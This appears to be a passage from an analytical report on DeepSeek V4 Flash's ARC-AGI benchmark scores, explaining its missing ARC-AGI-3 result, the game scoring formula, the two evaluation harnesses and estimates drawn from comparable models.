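The April version of V4 Flash was probably no better than V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. It scored 40 points on Artificial Analysis' index and V4 Pro scored 44, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. If it also trailed V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, post-training improved V4 Flash by 15 points or more there in about three months. This estimate is rough because it relies on a different model and a different organisation's test.

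The later results all come from ARC Prize and are easier to compare:

| Model | Listed under | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | 90.5% | 61.3% |
| V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% |

V4.1 Flash gained 11.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 in six weeks, more than chance would explain. The October update added 5.2 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek also lowered its input price when it released V4.1 Flash. Build Fast with AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Review* (2026) lists the input price as $0.15 per million tokens, close to the $0.14 charged when ARC Prize tested V4 Flash 0731. Anyone choosing a DeepSeek model for tasks like these now has little reason to prefer the July version.

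### The current leaders

OpenAI's GPT-6.2, listed under 17 November 2026, has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score in ARC Prize's index, at 95.8%. V4 Flash 0731 is 34.4 points behind it. When V4 Flash 0731 came out, it was about 31 points behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which scored 92.5%. The only entry newer than GPT-6.2 is Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, dated 20 November, which scored 49.3%.

The leading models have almost no room left to improve. GPT-6.2 missed 4.2%, or about five of the 120 tasks, and the scores of its closest rivals, such as Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, are too close to rank. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have reached a ceiling, with ten entries in the index tied at the top score of 98.5%, which suggests that the last task or two may be ambiguous or faulty. Both tests can still be used to distinguish a model like V4 Flash from the best models, but no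 longer to rank the best models.

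## Why there is no ARC-AGI-3 score, and what similar models suggest

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731's ARC-AGI-3 result was blank at all three reasoning levels in early August 2026 and was still blank in ARC Prize's index on 22 November. ARC Prize gives no reason on its page for the model.

The blank ARC-AGI-3 entry for V4 Flash does not mean it scored zero, since ARC Prize publishes scores as low as 0.17% in its index. Models with about the same ARC-AGI-2 score as V4 Flash scored between 0.17% and 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3. V4 Flash would most likely have scored between about 0.2% and 3%, but this is a guess.

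### Possible reasons for the blank

Half of the 38 models in the index have no ARC-AGI-3 score. Scores are missing for 14 of the 18 models listed before 2 September, but for only 5 of the 20 listed since. Kimi K3, V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Luna are among the 14, so V4 Flash's missing score may have nothing to do with the model itself.

There may be no score because ARC Prize chooses what it tests, or because it caps each run at $10,000. The November version of its testing policy also lets it leave out a reasoning level if API problems such as timeouts persist, and these problems are more common at high levels. ARC Prize may also have lacked time. It tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at High, and said this was because the testing window was short.

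In its policy, ARC Prize promises an explanation whenever it omits a reasoning level. That promise does not clearly cover omitting a whole test, so ARC Prize has not necessarily broken it by leaving V4 Flash's missing ARC-AGI-3 score unexplained.

The cost cap is unlikely to be an obstacle for such a cheap model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software in late July kept at most 175,000 characters of a game's history in the prompt. That is at most about 175,000 tokens, which would have cost 2.5 cents per action at DeepSeek's prices in early August. Writing 53,000 tokens before every action, roughly V4 Flash's average for a whole attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, would add 1.5 cents.

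At 4 cents per action, the $10,000 cap pays for 250,000 actions, or about 4,500 in each of the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times the typical human number of actions on a level, so a model could take 4,500 actions only in a game that took people 900. People who finished a game typically needed about eight minutes, so taking 900 actions would have meant making almost two per second. ARC Prize has also exceeded the cap for other models. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports runs that cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

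V4 Flash accepts only text, but that probably wasn't the obstacle either. The software describes each game screen in text, and the policy does not require a model to accept images. ARC Prize later tested both versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on ARC-AGI-3, so it had no lasting objection to testing DeepSeek's models on it. None of this shows which of the remaining reasons applied.

### What the games ask of a player

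The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in which each cell has one of 16 colours. On each turn, the player takes one action. *ARC-AGI-3* lists the possible actions as five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, though each game uses only some of them. Nothing moves between turns, so a model can deliberate for any length of time.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt in the paper begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise contains only instructions on how to reply.

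An invented game based on the earlier column puzzle shows what this involves. Clicking on a coloured cell fills its column with that colour, and a level ends when the colour reaches a white cell. In the first level, the white cell is directly below a blue one, so a few clicks reveal both the rule and the goal. In the second, the white cell is in the same row as the blue one, and the player has to discover that clicking a grey corner cell makes colours fill rows instead. In the third, the white cell shares neither a row nor a column with the blue one. The player has to fill the blue cell's column, click the grey cell, and then click the cell in the filled column that is in the same row as the white cell.

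In the puzzle version, the example pairs already show what the grey cell does, but in the game the player has to think of clicking it, notice what changes, and remember the result in later levels. Real games build up similarly, with a deliberately easy opening level and later levels that combine what the player has learned. The designers also checked that luck was not enough, aiming for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they tolerated occasional lucky wins on the opening level.

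ARC Prize describes the games as fully solvable by humans, by much the same standard it used for ARC-AGI-2. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score only 48% on the 25 public games.

### How extra actions lower the score

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs. For each completed level, the formula in *ARC-AGI-3* is

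level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. To find the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. An earlier version of the rules used the second-best person, according to ARC Prize's record of changes, which set a harder standard. Only actions in the game count, so a model loses nothing by reasoning at length.

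Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. Because the formula squares the ratio, a model that needs twice as many gets a quarter of the credit:

| Actions the model took | Level score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 60 | 11% |
| 100 | 4% |
| Not finished after 100 | 0% |

The last row reflects the cutoff at five times the baseline. The 1.15 in the formula limits the reward for playing faster than people. The paper's text gives a maximum of 115% per level, but its printed formula squares the limit and allows 132%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the score of a model that plays more slowly than people.

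Later levels have more weight. For a game with five levels, the formula is

game score = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) / 15

where S₁ is the score for the first level, and so on. Levels the model did not complete count as zero. The game score also can't exceed the share of the weight that belongs to completed levels, so a model cannot make up for unfinished levels by rushing through the early ones. The total is the average over all games. The paper uses five levels in its formula even though its design rules call for at least six. With six levels, the divisor would be 21.

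If a model completes the first two levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline and then gets stuck, it scores 25% on each. Its game score is (0.25 + 0.50) / 15, or 5%. If it had matched the baseline on those two levels, it would have scored 20%.

Completing only the opening level of one of the 55 games at the human baseline adds about 0.12 percentage points to the total score. A score of 0.17% could come from one or two opening levels, or from five or six completed at half the human efficiency. A model that completed only the opening level of every game at the human baseline would score 6.7%. However, the total does not show how the successes were distributed, because completing one whole game at the baseline adds 1.8 points, as much as 15 opening levels.

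### The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses

A model needs dozens of turns to finish a game, so its score depends partly on what the harness lets it remember. ARC Prize originally used one minimal set-up for every model, without tools. It wanted to exclude harnesses designed with these games in mind, because much of a model's score could then come from the designer's ideas. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

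OpenAI objected in July that the official set-up handicapped its models in a different way. After each action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 screens. People take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so a model that took as many could have the start of the level deleted from its history before it finished.

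OpenAI reran the public games, letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between turns and summarising older history (compaction) instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

By September, ARC Prize had adopted two harnesses. With the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both, and at each reasoning level the Provider Adapter run cost 34% to 60% less than the Standard one. It also scored much higher:

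| Reasoning level | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

ARC Prize reports Standard and Provider Adapter results separately because Standard results show how models compare under the same conditions, while Provider Adapter results show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Mixing them exaggerates differences between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, although only Astra had used the Provider Adapter. Astra's best Standard score, 62.7%, is fairer to compare with Sol's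 7.8%.

More reasoning does not always help in these games. In the Standard results, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as at Low. V4 Flash's scores on the grid puzzles rise from Low to High to Max, but that order might not hold on ARC-AGI-3. At Max, V4 Flash may write a lot of reasoning before each move, and the Standard harness would discard whatever the model did not copy into its notes.

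### What models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores achieved

The index has ARC-AGI-3 scores for eight models that scored between 50% and 80% on ARC-AGI-2:

| Model | Listed under (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 16 July | 52.6% | 0.32% |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July | 61.4% | no score |
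| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 August | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| V4.1 Flash | 10 September | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |

Claude Haiku 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Mercury 3 Preview scored within half a point of V4 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, too close to tell the models apart. But on ARC-AGI-3, Grok 4.7 scored about 59 times as high as Mercury 3 Preview.

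Some of this spread could come from different test conditions, because ARC Prize's index does not list the harness or the reasoning level for any score. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came out before the two harnesses were introduced, so ARC Prize probably tested them with the original set-up. The harness is uncertain for the other six models.

Other sources give a few of these details for stronger models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% at High. GPT-5.6's 7.78% came from the original set-up. GPT-6's 99.95% matches the Provider Adapter result at High in the table above, so the index evidently shows the higher of that model's two results.

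ARC-AGI-2 scores are also a poor predictor of ARC-AGI-3 scores among stronger models. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3%, but Gemini scored 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3, more than twelve times GPT-5.6's score. The harness may account for much of that gap, since changing it moved GPT-6 Astra's score by up to 80 points at the same reasoning level.

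Few models score in the middle of the range. Of the 19 with an ARC-AGI-3 score, ten got about 10% or less and six got more than 96%, including GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. ARC Prize noticed that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. A modest improvement in figuring out the rules could therefore raise the score a lot. A model that is good at grid puzzles may still lack the ability to figure out a game's rules, because the puzzles give all the evidence at once and show the task through examples.

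### A plausible range for V4 Flash

ARC-AGI-2 scores still suggest a rough upper limit for V4 Flash's ARC-AGI-3 score. None of the eight models in the table exceeded 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3, and V4 Flash had no obvious advantage over them.

The most relevant comparisons suggest a lower figure. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which came out within about two weeks of V4 Flash, scored 0.32% and 2.11%. Claude Opus 4.6, whose test conditions are known, scored 0.50% at Max with the original set-up. CAISI measured it at 63% on ARC-AGI-2, close to V4 Flash's 61.4%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4 Flash, scored 3.26%. It is clearly better than V4 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, so it probably would have beaten it on ARC-AGI-3 as well.

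These results make a score between about 0.2% and 3% plausible for V4 Flash under the conditions of August 2026. The model might have done better with a harness that kept its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled with one, but there is no comparable result for a model as weak at these games as V4 Flash probably is.

The range is a guess because it rests on a few models that differ from V4 Flash in training and perhaps in test conditions. DeepSeek's July training focused on agent tasks, which could have made the model better at acting, observing the result and changing its plan. Grok 4.7, which has the same ARC-AGI-2 score, reached 10% on ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol can finish commercial video games, yet it scored only 7.8% with the original set-up.

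Anyone could get better evidence by running V4 Flash on the 25 public games, since the model's weights and ARC Prize's test software are available. The result would not translate directly into an official score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. But in its current policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the Semi-Private set and expects higher scores on the hidden games.
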